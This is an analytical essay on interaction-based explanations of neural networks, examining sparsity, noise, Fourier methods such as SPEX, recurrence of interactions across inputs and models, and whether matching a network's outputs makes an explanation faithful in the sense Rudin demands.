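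Ren and colleagues tested whether the size of the input parts affects sparsity. Using a network that recognises the handwritten digit 3, they enlarged the image regions from 3 × 3 pixels to 5 × 5 and 7 × 7, and the effects remained sparse at every size. This is reassuring, but the task is simple, and the test compared only how quickly the effects shrink from the largest to the smallest. They did not check whether an analyst would draw the same conclusions at each size about which areas of the image work together.

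As an alternative, the same team mentions selecting the parts with the largest Shapley values. The parts left in the background would then probably matter less, but the problem in the example above would remain, because even a less important part can interact with a selected one.

### Why noise is a problem for AND effects

If only a few effects are large, a researcher may be able to find them without running the network on every masked version of the input. Kang and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this in 2024. It borrows an idea from screening soldiers for syphilis. When few are infected, a doctor can use fewer tests by testing several blood samples mixed together.

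The algorithm chooses masked versions of the input that reveal the totals for groups of AND effects. Suppose one group contains two large effects that add up to 7. If a different grouping separates them and shows that one is 5, the other must be 2. The algorithm finds the remaining effects by repeatedly subtracting the known ones. If K effects are nonzero among n parts, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to K × n instead of 2ⁿ. For 50 effects among 100 parts, that is some multiple of 5,000. The proof assumes that the nonzero effects are scattered at random over the possible sets of parts, but real interactions often share parts.

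The team later reported that this algorithm fails in practice because AND effects amplify noise. "Noise" here means small, irregular differences between the outputs for different masked inputs, since a network normally gives the same output each time for the same masked input. An AND effect of order k adds and subtracts 2^k outputs. Ren and colleagues point out that if the errors in these outputs are independent, the variance of the effect is 2^k times the variance of one output. For an interaction among ten parts, the variance is 1,024 times as large and the typical error is 32 times as large.

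Small errors in the outputs can easily create interactions that aren't really there. Suppose revealing all ten parts raises the output by 5, effects count as salient above 2% of that, or 0.1, and each output has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Applying the AND formula directly would produce about 140 salient effects from the errors alone, nearly all of them among five or more parts. The Shanghai group avoids most of these by letting its fit differ slightly from the network's outputs. Part of the sparsity it reports therefore depends on treating small irregularities as noise. That is reasonable if they are noise, but the fit would also smooth away a real pattern of the same size.

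### Replacing ANDs with a Fourier transform

In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues switched to a Fourier transform, which describes the same outputs using a different basis, or set of building blocks. Let f(S) be the output when the parts in S are visible. The coefficient for a set of parts T is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| f(S), summed over every set S,

where |S∩T| is the number of parts of T that are visible. For any T except the empty set, this is half the difference between two averages: the average output when an even number of the parts in T are visible, and the average when an odd number are. In the example with a, b and c, the average output is 3.125 when a and c are both visible or both hidden, and 1.5 when only one of them is visible. The coefficient for the pair is therefore about 0.81.

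Every coefficient is an average over all the masked versions, so independent errors tend to cancel. With ten parts, the variance of a coefficient is 1/1,024 of the variance of one output. The coefficients are also smaller than AND effects, which offsets some of this benefit and leaves a gain mainly for low-order interactions. An AND effect of 1 between two parts contributes 0.25 to the coefficient for that pair, and its signal-to-noise ratio is about 16 times as high as in the AND formula. An AND effect of 1 among all ten parts contributes only 1/1,024 to any coefficient and is no easier to detect than in the AND formula.

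SPEX finds the large coefficients in three steps.

1. It runs the model on carefully designed sets of masked versions. A Fourier transform of each set gives the totals for groups of coefficients, and because few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one that matters.
2. It repeats each set with some parts switched between visible and hidden, to work out which coefficient that is. Switching the word "never" reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set includes "never" and leaves the others unchanged, so the pattern of reversals identifies the set. Switching one word at a time would take as many repeats as there are words. SPEX switches combinations of words instead, chosen using an error-correcting code of the kind engineers use to send messages over noisy channels. This takes far fewer repeats and tolerates some mistakes.
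3. It subtracts each identified coefficient from the other groups that contain it, which exposes more coefficients, and continues until it finds no more.

The result is a sum that predicts the output for any masked version of the input. In one test of SPEX, the parts were sentences from several Wikipedia articles, and a model had to combine facts from them to answer a question. The interactions SPEX found agreed with the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. SPEX needs only a model's outputs, so the team could also apply it to GPT-4o mini, whose weights OpenAI has not published.

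The main drawback of SPEX is that it needs about 20,000 runs for an input with 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* reduces this roughly tenfold by using the fact that when a set of parts has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets often do too. In two tasks, the team removed one part at a time from the sets with the largest coefficients, and more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also in that group.

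ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked versions of the input and trains a collection of decision trees to predict the outputs. Decision trees suit this because they build up combinations one part at a time. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. ProxySPEX reproduced the outputs about 15–25% better than a linear model with one number per part. SPEX needed many more runs to do so. It beat the linear model at identifying influential parts on only one of four tasks when given 8n log₂ n runs for an input of n parts, or about 16,000 runs for 256 parts.

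Both methods lose the exact match with the network that the Shanghai group offers as its answer to Rudin. Each produces a fitted model that disagrees with the network on some masked versions of the input, which is how Rudin describes a surrogate. ProxySPEX is even less direct, because its coefficients describe decision trees that imitate the network. At present, a researcher can compute an exact sum for about ten input parts or an approximate one for hundreds.

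The problem of unfamiliar inputs also gets worse with more parts. If each word has an even chance of being hidden, almost every masked version of a 256-word review is missing between 100 and 155 words. A good average score on these versions means that the sum predicts how the model handles text with about half its words missing. The score is much weaker evidence about the complete review, or the review with one or two words removed, which are probably the cases a reader cares about.

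### Which patterns count as simple

The earlier parity example, in which the output depends on whether the number of visible parts is odd, needs only a constant and one other term in a Fourier basis. The table shows how many nonzero terms, including any constant, each basis needs for three rules about ten parts.

| The output is 1 when | AND effects | OR effects | Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
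| all ten parts are visible | 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| at least one part is visible | 1,023 | 1 | 1,024 |
| an odd number of parts is visible | 1,023 | 1,023 | 2 |

Each rule is simple in one basis and about as complicated as possible in the other two. A sparse description in ANDs and ORs therefore shows only that those building blocks suit the network's outputs. Zhang and colleagues accept much of this. They write that AND-OR interactions are "not the only possible representation" of what a network does, and describe their method as projecting the network's real patterns onto interactions.

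They could reasonably reply that ANDs and ORs are easier to understand than parities. People naturally say that a review is negative because it contains "boring" or "disappointing", but hardly anyone would say that its score depends on whether an even number of four particular words is present. Ease of understanding is a good reason to prefer one basis for an explanation, but it is a fact about readers rather than the network.

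The choice of basis affects the number of interactions much more than their order. Any sum of AND effects among at most three parts can be rewritten as a sum of Fourier terms for sets of at most three parts, and vice versa. The same holds for OR effects and for every other maximum order, so the choice among these bases doesn't affect whether low-order terms are enough.

This makes the Berkeley team's results useful support for the Shanghai group's. The Berkeley researchers replaced hidden words with a mask symbol, treated every word of a review as a part and used a Fourier basis, and they still found that a few mostly low-order terms could reproduce much of a model's behaviour. *SPEX* reports that the important interactions usually involved fewer than five parts, and it cites several other groups that also found sparse, low-order patterns in neural networks. The Shanghai group's finding is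 therefore unlikely to come only from its baselines, hand-picked phrases or fitting procedure.

The evidence supports the general claim that outputs depend mainly on small groups of input parts, but not the Shanghai group's counts of salient interactions. Those counts depend on the basis. For instance, a single AND among three parts becomes eight Fourier terms.

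## Whether the same interactions recur across inputs and networks

A sum of interaction effects can match a set of die rolls exactly, but a second set of rolls would put the large effects on different groups of parts. Li and Zhang reason that if interactions are more than a rewriting of a network's output, the same ones should keep turning up. In 2023 they set four tests for a trained network:

- A few interactions account for its output on each input.
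- The same interactions are salient in other inputs of the same class.
- Other networks trained for the same task have the same salient interactions.
- Each interaction consistently pushes towards or away from one class.

The networks they used all passed the first test. Each was a small classifier that judged noughts-and-crosses boards, worked out a location from wifi signals, recognised a handwritten 3, detected glasses in photographs of faces, or identified 3D models of motorbikes.

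### What agreement in outputs would predict

The same interactions might recur across two networks simply because the networks give the same outputs on masked inputs. The AND formula uses only those outputs, so if they are identical, the AND effects are too, however differently the networks compute them.

If two networks' outputs are close but not identical, their low-order effects must also be close. Suppose the outputs never differ by more than 0.05 on any masked version of an input. Because an AND effect of order k combines 2^k outputs, the two networks' effects can differ by at most 0.1 for one part and 0.2 for a pair, but by up to 3.2 for six parts. Low-order interactions should therefore recur more often than high-order ones, even if order has nothing to do with how networks reason.

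Recurrence is still informative. Training pushes two networks towards similar outputs on complete inputs, but it doesn't require similar outputs when parts of the input are removed, such as a motorbike's wheels or half the words in a sentence. If the same interactions recur, the networks respond similarly to partial inputs as well as complete ones.

### Other inputs of the same class

To compare inputs, Li and Zhang marked the same eight to ten parts on every object, such as the forehead, eyes and nose on a face. For each class, they built a "dictionary" of the interactions that were salient in the most inputs. With the threshold for salience at 10% of the largest effect, dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions covered, on average, more than 60–80% of an input's salient interactions. With a threshold of 5%, the same coverage took 40 to 150 interactions.

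In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported similar results for inputs with nine parts. A dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the salient ones in 50 photographs of faces with glasses, and 68.7% in 100 motorbike inputs.

The team gives no figure for coverage by chance, but it can be estimated. Nine parts allow 1,022 AND and OR interactions, so 100 picked at random would cover about 10% of a random list. The real dictionary has an advantage because the team chose entries that were frequent in the same inputs used to measure its coverage. If each input had 30 salient interactions chosen at random, the 100 most frequent would cover about 25% of them for the faces and 20% for the motorbikes. The measured figures are far higher.

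A fairer comparison would also account for order, the number of parts in an interaction. Nine parts form 9 single-part sets and 36 pairs, and each set can have an AND and an OR interaction, for a total of 90. If most salient interactions involve only one or two parts, a dictionary of all 90 would cover most of them without containing anything specific to faces or motorbikes. One way to check would be to build a dictionary from faces without glasses and see how well it covers faces with glasses.

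### Other networks trained for the same task

For the third test, Li and Zhang compared pairs of networks that had different starting weights or different designs. They calculated what share of one network's salient interactions were also salient in the other. The share was between 50% and 95%, and it rose when they kept only the stronger interactions of the first network. For two networks of the same design that recognised a handwritten 3, for instance, the share was 61% when they included all the first network's interactions with effects above 5% of the largest, and 95% when they included only those above 30%.

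They report a random control only for this test. When they replaced both lists with random sets of parts, the overlap was usually below 5%. About that much overlap is expected by chance, since 50 sets are 4.9% of the 1,024 possible with ten parts.

However, the control drew sets of every size, while salient interactions tend to be small. Ten parts have only 175 sets with one to three members. Two random lists of 50 from those sets would overlap by 29% on average, and two lists from only the 55 single parts and pairs would overlap by 91%. The reported overlap is probably above chance, but measuring by how much would require a control with the same mix of set sizes.

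The networks that recognised a 3 were also at least 99.99% accurate, so they agreed almost perfectly on complete images. Their high-order effects were much less stable than their low-order ones. When Li and Zhang slightly altered the images to mislead one of these networks, the first-order effects changed by 0.81 times their original size and the sixth-order effects by 14.89 times. Some of that increase is expected, because high-order effects combine more outputs.

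### A consistent push towards one class

The fourth test measures how consistently an interaction raises or lowers the score. If an interaction is salient in ten motorbike inputs and raises the motorbike score in nine of them, its consistency is 0.9. It would also be 0.9 if the interaction lowered the score in nine of the ten. The average consistency over all interactions, with more weight on the frequent ones, was usually above 0.8.

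Random signs would give 0.5 only for interactions that appear in many inputs. They would give 0.62 on average for interactions that appear in ten inputs, 0.75 for those in two and always 1 for those in only one. The weighting reduces this problem, so 0.8 is probably better than chance.

Li and Zhang call this property "discrimination power", but they calculate it within one class at a time. An interaction between the light, the front wheel and the middle of the frame raised the motorbike score in all five motorbikes they show. It might also raise the motorbike score of a bicycle, but the test would not reveal this. Positive effects are also likely to be common in any correctly classified input, because the effects together must raise the score from its value for the fully masked input to its value for the complete input.

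### Noise, shortcuts and noughts and crosses

Li and Zhang also created three extreme cases in which they expected networks not to learn recurring interactions. These cases are useful controls because a pattern produced by the formula alone should still appear in them.

In the first case they gave random labels to some of the wifi training data. In the second they added noise to the wifi signals by replacing each input x with (1 − δ)x + δε, where ε is random noise and δ is its strength. As either kind of noise increased, dictionaries covered fewer of the salient interactions and the signs became less consistent. Recurrence therefore depends on whether the network has found a pattern in the data. This is good evidence against the idea that interactions are only a mathematical game, though noisy training probably also makes a network's masked outputs more erratic.

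In the third case they coloured every picture of a bird blue and every picture of background red. Networks trained on these pictures were 100% accurate, and interactions between several parts made up little of their total effect. This seems to be a correct result rather than a failure of the method, because any blue patch is enough to identify a bird without combining patches. An explanation that showed this could expose similar shortcuts, such as the X-ray networks' reliance on text about the equipment.

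Noughts and crosses allows a different check because its rule is known. X wins by filling any one of eight lines, and both networks trained on finished boards classified every board correctly. Li and Zhang grouped the winning boards by line and found that an interaction usually had a similar effect on different boards in a group. A more direct test would count how often the strongest AND interaction is the winning line itself. Even a network that makes no mistakes might fail this test, because masking gives a square an average value that no real board contains, and the rules of the game don't determine the right output for such a board. The networks that Ren and colleagues trained to imitate known logical rules did well on a direct comparison of this kind.

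### Sharing between language models

Language models are a harder test, because different companies train them on different text. In their August 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues compared two pairs of models, including Qwen2.5-7B and a DeepSeek model based on Llama. They counted an AND interaction as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign. Sharing was highest for single words and pairs. They drew no strong conclusions about orders eight to ten, where there were very few interactions.

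In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (June 2026), Lou, Yan and colleagues made a broader comparison of 16 open models, from BERT to Qwen3-8B, using 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. For each pair of models, they chose a next word that both ranked highly, then extracted the interactions among ten words of the prompt.

Of the 80 salient interactions each model had per prompt, the models shared between 2 and 22 on average, or at most about 28%. Two models with 80 interactions each, chosen at random from the 2,046 possible ones, would share one or two with the same sign. They would share about nine if all 80 involved at most three words. The lowest counts are therefore close to chance, and the highest are well above it.

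Lou and colleagues focus more on how much the shared interactions contribute to the score. They add up the shared and unshared effects separately, take the absolute value of each total, and divide the shared value by the sum of the two. Between the more advanced models, this fraction was 60.99–77.46%. They describe this as more than two thirds, which is true only of the upper part of the range.

The measure also hides any cancellation among the unshared effects. Suppose a model has ten shared effects of 0.3 each and 70 unshared effects of size 0.1, of which 40 are positive and 30 negative. The shared effects add up to 3 and the unshared ones to 1, so the fraction is 75%. But the sizes of the unshared effects add up to 7, more than twice the shared total. Lou and colleagues report that unshared effects largely cancel and interpret them as noise, but these effects could also be real responses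 with opposite signs.

Lou and colleagues' choice of next word builds in some agreement, because both models must already rank the word highly. This may also help explain why advanced models share more interactions than weaker ones, since good models are more likely to agree on the next word. BERT and RoBERTa, two of the low-scoring models, were also at a disadvantage because they were trained to fill gaps in text instead of continuing it. Lou and colleagues call their evidence heuristic and say the cause of the sharing is still unknown. They did not test larger models or closed ones such as those behind the leading chatbots.

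Chen and colleagues found an overlap of only 21% when they repeated the extraction on one model and sentence. So if two models share few interactions, the cause may be the extraction rather than the models. An important missing comparison is to repeat the extraction on each model with different starting values, which would show how much overlap is possible.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to fit several networks together and favour the interactions they share, because unshared ones may come from overfitting. But interactions that come from overfitting are still part of what a network does. If only one hospital's network relies on the make of the X-ray machine, that interaction is not shared, but the hospital needs to know about it. A shared interaction can also be a bad reason for a decision. The group has also audited how language models reach legal judgments, in work that Zhang and colleagues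 cite in their study of fine-tuning. An auditor looking for an improper influence, such as a defendant's race, needs to find it whether one model uses it or all of them do.

### Networks trained on separate data

In the August 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues also used sharing to measure how well a network's interactions generalise, or carry over to new data. They split the training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, in half. They trained one network on the first half and another of the same design on the second half, which they treated as test data. A salient interaction in the first network counted as generalisable if the second network also had it, with the same sign.

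By this measure, more than 70% of first-order effects generalised, but only 32.75% of sixth-order effects did. Over all orders, 42.7% of positive effects and 31.6% of negative effects generalised. These percentages are shares of the effects' total size, not their number, so more than half of the total effect was specific to one network, although both networks had the same design and learned from the same kind of images.

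The team infers that low-order interactions generalise better. The sharp fall in overlap between orders one and six is consistent with that, but it could also arise because the formula magnifies small differences in high-order effects. Comparing two networks trained on the same half of the data, from different random starting weights, would help to distinguish these explanations. If they also shared only about a third of their sixth-order effects, the low overlap would have little to do with differences in the training data.

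### Complex interactions during training

The group has also followed interactions through training. Ren and colleagues (2024) observed two phases in several kinds of network trained on images, sentences and 3D objects. Before training, when the weights are random, interactions of medium order dominate, which is unsurprising because ten parts form 252 sets of five but only 10 of one.

In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions shrink almost to nothing while low-order ones grow. In the second, the network gradually acquires interactions of higher and higher order. The second phase begins at about the time the gap between training error and test error starts to widen, the usual sign of overfitting. Ren and colleagues also derive the two phases mathematically and report that the theory predicts well how the orders change in real networks.

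Zhang and colleagues found the same sequence in 2026, in a network trained for 256 passes through its data. After eight passes, the first and second orders accounted for most of the effect. Because a network's outputs grow during training, both teams divide the effects at each stage by their average strength. Their graphs therefore show each order's share of the total, not whether an effect has shrunk in absolute terms.

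The timing is some of the better evidence that interactions measure something real, because the group calculates the gap in error without using interactions. But the timing doesn't show that complex interactions cause overfitting. A network that memorises individual examples becomes more sensitive to exact combinations of parts, so high-order effects might be another measure of the same change.

### Fine-tuning

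Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which a language model learns from prompts paired with good answers. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several small open models on datasets of emotional language, legal questions and general instructions. They sorted interactions into those that training removed, preserved throughout, or added.

Most of the removed interactions disappeared within about the first 1,000 training steps. They were mainly high-order, their positive and negative effects nearly cancelled, and almost none were shared with another model. The preserved interactions were mostly low-order, and in most cases more than half of their total effect was shared. After the early stage, training mainly added high-order interactions that other models lacked, while the gap between training and test error grew. The team concludes that fine-tuning mostly removes noise, but only for a short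 time, and that developers could use interactions to decide when to stop.

The team's definitions partly explain the contrast between preserved and removed interactions. A preserved interaction must stay above the threshold at every stage. Strong interactions are more likely to do this, and also more likely to exceed the threshold in a second model.

The team also tried to predict the next word from each group of interactions alone. The preserved interactions gave a lower error than the removed ones, but the comparison is unfair. The removed effects nearly cancel, so their log odds sum to about 0, which gives any word a probability of about 50%. The calculation also leaves out the model's score when the selected words are hidden. If that score were −6 and the preserved effects added 5, the log odds would be −1 and the probability 27%. Leaving out the −6 would raise the probability to more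 than 99%.

### Small changes to a prompt

The results least favourable to recurrence come from Qin and colleagues, who gave 50 open models the same multiple-choice questions in five slightly different formats. When changing the format changed a model's answer, only 2.7–6.8% of the salient interactions kept their sign and roughly their size. About half reversed sign, as would happen if the signs were random.

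To compare models, Qin and colleagues calculate a score from the effects a and b that an interaction has in two formats:

|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|) / 2).

This measure is 0 if an interaction's effect stays the same, about 0.67 if it doubles, and 2 if it reverses sign. The average over every interaction that is salient in either format ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B, so even the most stable model's interactions changed a great deal.

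Larger models, fine-tuned models, and models given worked examples in the prompt were more stable. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some parts of the network, were less stable. In every comparison, low-order interactions changed least and accounted for most of the improvement.

Some of the instability may come from the fit, but models with more stable interactions also tended to give more consistent answers, so the score reflects at least some differences in how models behave. This link also suggests that whether interactions recur depends heavily on whether outputs agree, even when a model is compared with itself.

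## Whether matching a network's outputs makes an explanation faithful

Zhang and colleagues call their sums faithful because a few terms closely reproduce a network's output on every masked version of an input. But Rudin does not count an explanation as faithful if it uses different features from the model, however closely their outputs match.

The figures on each side also measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) divides every test of faithfulness into what it compares, how it scores each comparison and how it combines the scores. Rudin's hypothetical 90% is the share of people for whom the explanation's prediction matches the model's. The 99.7% that Zhang and colleagues report is based on squared errors between the explanation's outputs and the network's on masked versions of single inputs. The 99.7% is therefore not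 an improvement on the 90%, and neither figure concerns the steps inside the network.

### Two programs with identical interactions

Suppose a clinic wants to flag patients who have at least two of three symptoms: fever, cough and rash. Each symptom is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Two programs could do this:

- *Count* adds up the three numbers and flags the patient if the total is at least 2.
- *Pairs* checks for fever with cough, fever with rash, and cough with rash, and flags the patient if any check succeeds.

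The programs agree on all eight combinations of symptoms. To explain the result for a patient with all three, a researcher hides symptoms by setting them to 0. The output is 1 when at least two symptoms are visible and 0 otherwise. The AND formula gives an effect of 0 for each single symptom, 1 for each pair, and 1 − 3 + 0 − 0 = −2 for all three together.

These effects are the same for both programs, because their outputs are the same. Adding OR effects doesn't help, since they too depend only on the outputs.

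Neither program subtracts 2, but a third program could add 1 for each pair of symptoms present and subtract 2 if all three are present. The interactions describe the third program's arithmetic exactly, but the outputs don't show which of the three programs the clinic is running.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the program. If a programmer deletes the check for fever with cough from Pairs, it stops flagging patients who have only those two symptoms but still flags patients who have all three. The programmer can't make the same deletion in Count, because it has no separate check for fever with cough.

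Trained networks can also reach the same answers by different steps. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two methods that networks learn for modular addition, the arithmetic by which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Both place the numbers on a circle. The Clock method multiplies coordinates to add the two numbers' angles, which gives another point on the circle. The Pizza method averages the two numbers' positions, which gives a point inside the circle, and finds the answer from the slice containing that point.

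Unlike Count and Pairs, these networks give different scores even when their answers agree. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the formulas. To add a and b, the Pizza method multiplies its score for every possible answer by |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, where k sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The Clock method has no such factor. The factor is zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then the centre, which belongs to no slice. Interactions calculated from the scores could therefore differ between the two networks. Such a difference would show that the networks compute different functions, but two networks with identical interactions may still take different steps.

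### Behavioural and explanatory faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness, which can be used to tell these cases apart. One kind, behavioural faithfulness, requires only that outputs match, so by this standard Count, Pairs and the list of interactions are each a perfect explanation of the others.

Explanatory faithfulness also depends on whether the intermediate values match. For a patient with fever and cough, the explanation "it counts the symptoms" gives an intermediate value of 2. Count also computes 2, but Pairs computes three values, 1, 0 and 0. The list of interactions has no intermediate values to compare. Even if we read its terms as steps, the −2 would match nothing in either program.

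Ayonrinde and Jaburi relate this to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and how the hardware carries it out. Count and Pairs compute the same thing by different algorithms. Explanatory faithfulness concerns the algorithm, while interactions describe only what the system computes. The Shanghai group's approach is common in this respect. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) notes that post hoc methods typically aim for behavioural faithfulness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on networks' internal workings, would also class the group's method as behavioural, because it studies a network through pairs of inputs and outputs.

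Whether two networks take "the same steps" also depends on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks share one abstract algorithm despite low-level differences. The algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Anyone who requires an explanation to be faithful therefore has to say at what level of detail the steps should match.

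An explanation can answer Rudin's complaint about features without matching the network at every layer, and the interaction method partly answers it. If a network ignores one of its inputs, hiding that input never changes the output, and the formulas give zero for every effect that includes it. If hiding the input changes the output of at least one masked version, at least one effect that includes it is not zero. So if a network received a defendant's race but ignored it, race could not appear in an exact list of its interactions. This is an advantage over the kind of surrogate ProPublica fitted to COMPAS scores.

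### A good match to the network and a poor match to the world

An explanation can closely match a network's outputs and still miss the part of the network that makes it useful. In Eshbaugh's insurance experiment, a close linear imitation of a network predicted actual costs worse than an ordinary linear model did. In another experiment, on Californian house prices, Eshbaugh trained a network on the middle 80% of the income range, fitted a linear surrogate to imitate it, and tested both models on the lowest and highest tenths as well as the middle.

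| Income range | Share of the network's variation matched | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 29% | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Middle 80% | about 65% | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Highest tenth | about 65% | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate matched the network equally well in the middle range and in the highest tenth. Yet its price predictions were much less accurate than the network's in the middle range and more accurate in the highest tenth, a difference the match did not reveal.

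An exact sum of interactions has the same outputs as the network on the masked versions it covers, including the same errors, so it cannot have this problem there. A shortened sum could, because the small part it misses may matter for the decision someone cares about.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even perfect accuracy and perfect faithfulness would not show that a model works in the same way as the thing it predicts. Accuracy compares the model's predictions with what happens, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from the type of X-ray machine and is always right in one hospital. A fully faithful explanation would show that the network relies on the machine type, but it would not justify concluding that the machine causes pneumonia.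 Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, which scientists then have to check against other evidence. The same caution applies to interpretable models, since a short, readable rule may also rest on a coincidence in the data.

### Does exact matching refute Rudin?

Rudin argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would make the black box unnecessary. The matching property provides perfect fidelity only on the masked versions of one input. If the input is divided into ten parts, the sum gives the network's outputs on all 1,024 masked versions, so it can replace the network for those versions. This saves no work, because the researcher had to run the network on all 1,024 versions to calculate the sum.

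Each input needs its own sum. In the earlier loan model, every £10,000 of income adds 2 points. A sum calculated for someone who earns £30,000, with a baseline of zero, would give someone who earns £50,000 only 6 points instead of 10. To explain 1,000 applications with ten parts each, the bank would have to run its model about a million times. It would then have 1,000 separate sums and still need the model for the next applicant. The matching property therefore does not refute Rudin's claim about the whole model.

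Rudin wrote that explanations "cannot have perfect fidelity with respect to the original model", which is a claim about the model as a whole. The interaction-based reply does refute a broader claim, which she did not make, that no exact account of a black box exists for any set of inputs. That claim was never very plausible, since a table of the outputs would refute it too.

The group's more interesting result is that the sums are short, but a short sum usually only approximates the network's output. So even for a single input, the explanation that people can read differs slightly from the network, as Rudin would expect.

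The difference is small, though, and the researcher can measure it on every masked version. This answers part of Rudin's worry that people cannot know whether an explanation is correct. But a close match with the network's outputs does not show whether the network is more like Count or Pairs.

### Changes other than hiding

A loan applicant is more likely to ask about the effect of earning an extra £1,000 than the effect of replacing their income with a baseline value, but the interactions measure only the second effect.

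Suppose the clinic starts to rate fever as 0, 1 or 2 and leaves both programs, Count and Pairs, unchanged, with Pairs treating any rating above 0 as a fever. A patient with a severe fever and no other symptom now scores 2, so Count flags them and Pairs does not. For the earlier patient, who had all three symptoms at a rating of 1, the two programs still have identical interactions. Those interactions match both programs exactly, but they can't be used to tell that the programs disagree about the patient with the severe fever.

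Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. It covers methods that give each input feature a single number and have two properties:

- *Completeness.* The numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baseline.
- *Linearity.* If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's number depends only on that feature's own function.

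SHAP has both properties. The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds to small changes in a feature, such as whether it rises or falls as income increases. If the model could be any function in a sufficiently rich class, such as ordinary neural networks, no test based on these numbers is guaranteed to do better than guessing. For example, a test that recognises every falling model at least 80% of the time must mistake some rising model for a falling one at least 80% of the time.

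This is because the baseline can be far from the input. Suppose an applicant earns £50,000 and the baseline is zero. In one model, the score rises steadily from 0 points at zero income to 6 at £50,000, and keeps rising. In another, it rises from 0 to 7 points at £40,000, then falls by a point for every further £10,000, so it is also 6 at £50,000. Both models give the applicant's income an attribution of 6, but a pay rise would increase the applicant's score in the first model and reduce it in the second.

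The theorem doesn't mention interactions, which give a number to every set of features, but the impossibility carries over to exact lists of them when the question is about small changes and the baseline lies outside the range of those changes. The models that Bilodeau and colleagues construct in their proof are sums of separate functions of single features. In such models, every interaction between two or more features is zero and each single effect equals the attribution, so the interactions add no information to the attributions. In the income example, the rising and falling models each have one effect, of 6.

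It does not carry over to questions about hiding parts of the input, which interactions answer better than Shapley values do. Suppose part a has an effect of 1 by itself, b has no effect by itself, and a and b together add a further −2. The Shapley value of a includes half of that −2, so it is 1 − 1 = 0, which suggests that a makes no difference. But hiding a in the complete input removes both the 1 and the −2, which raises the output from −1 to 0.

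The theorem assumes continuous inputs, and a word cannot change by a tiny amount. However, Bilodeau and colleagues say the same proof would work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. Whether or not the theorem applies to text, the effect of 0.41 for "laws of motion" cannot show how the model would respond if "thermodynamics" replaced "motion", because that replacement does not produce a masked version of the physics prompt.

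Impossibility theorems like this one concern the worst case, and attributions might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if the output was sensitive to a feature at all, and which way to change the feature to raise the output. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Methods that use only the network's behavior near the input, such as the gradient, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better than guessing on images. The experiments did not include interactions, so they don't show whether interactions would do better on real networks.

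*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion using a different test. An explanation counts as informative if it narrows down what the model might predict for randomly drawn inputs more than the prediction being explained already does. SHAP fails this test if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, and passes if the depth is limited. The negative results hold even when the user receives any finite number of explanations.

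Similar reasoning applies to matched outputs. If we know only that a function is continuous, knowing 1,024 of its outputs puts no limit on its value at a new point drawn at random. If we also know a limit on how fast the function can change, each known output restricts the outputs nearby. This gives some support to Rudin's preference for models of restricted form, because we can infer more from one case about others.

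Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on inputs changed in the ways that matter to the user. In one example, the changes are to ten pixels where an X-ray might have a watermark. They calculate that about 20,000 runs could detect whether changing these pixels by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. The test would have no false alarms and would detect over 90% of the models that respond this way, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. The Shanghai group's method also runs the model repeatedly, but only to test the effect of hiding parts of the input.

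### Interactions as a property of the whole network

The Shanghai group does not claim to have found the neurons that produce each interaction. Ren and colleagues write that a nonzero effect means the network's function as a whole must encode an AND relationship, even though no neuron explicitly models it. Zhang and colleagues add that interactions, unlike individual neurons, carry over between networks, which they take to suggest that interactions may be more fundamental.

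This makes some sense, because shuffling the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's function unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect the twelfth neuron in one network to resemble the twelfth in another. Describing the whole function avoids that problem. But then saying that a function "encodes" an interaction means only that the formula gives a nonzero number. In that sense, Count encodes a −2 for its three symptoms.

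Ren and colleagues go further and say that four properties guarantee a faithful explanation: sparsity, matching, recurrence across inputs and a consistent push towards one category. All four depend only on the network's outputs, so Count and Pairs must either both pass or both fail each one. The properties can show that interactions give a compact and stable description of what a network does, but they cannot guarantee that the description follows the network's own steps.

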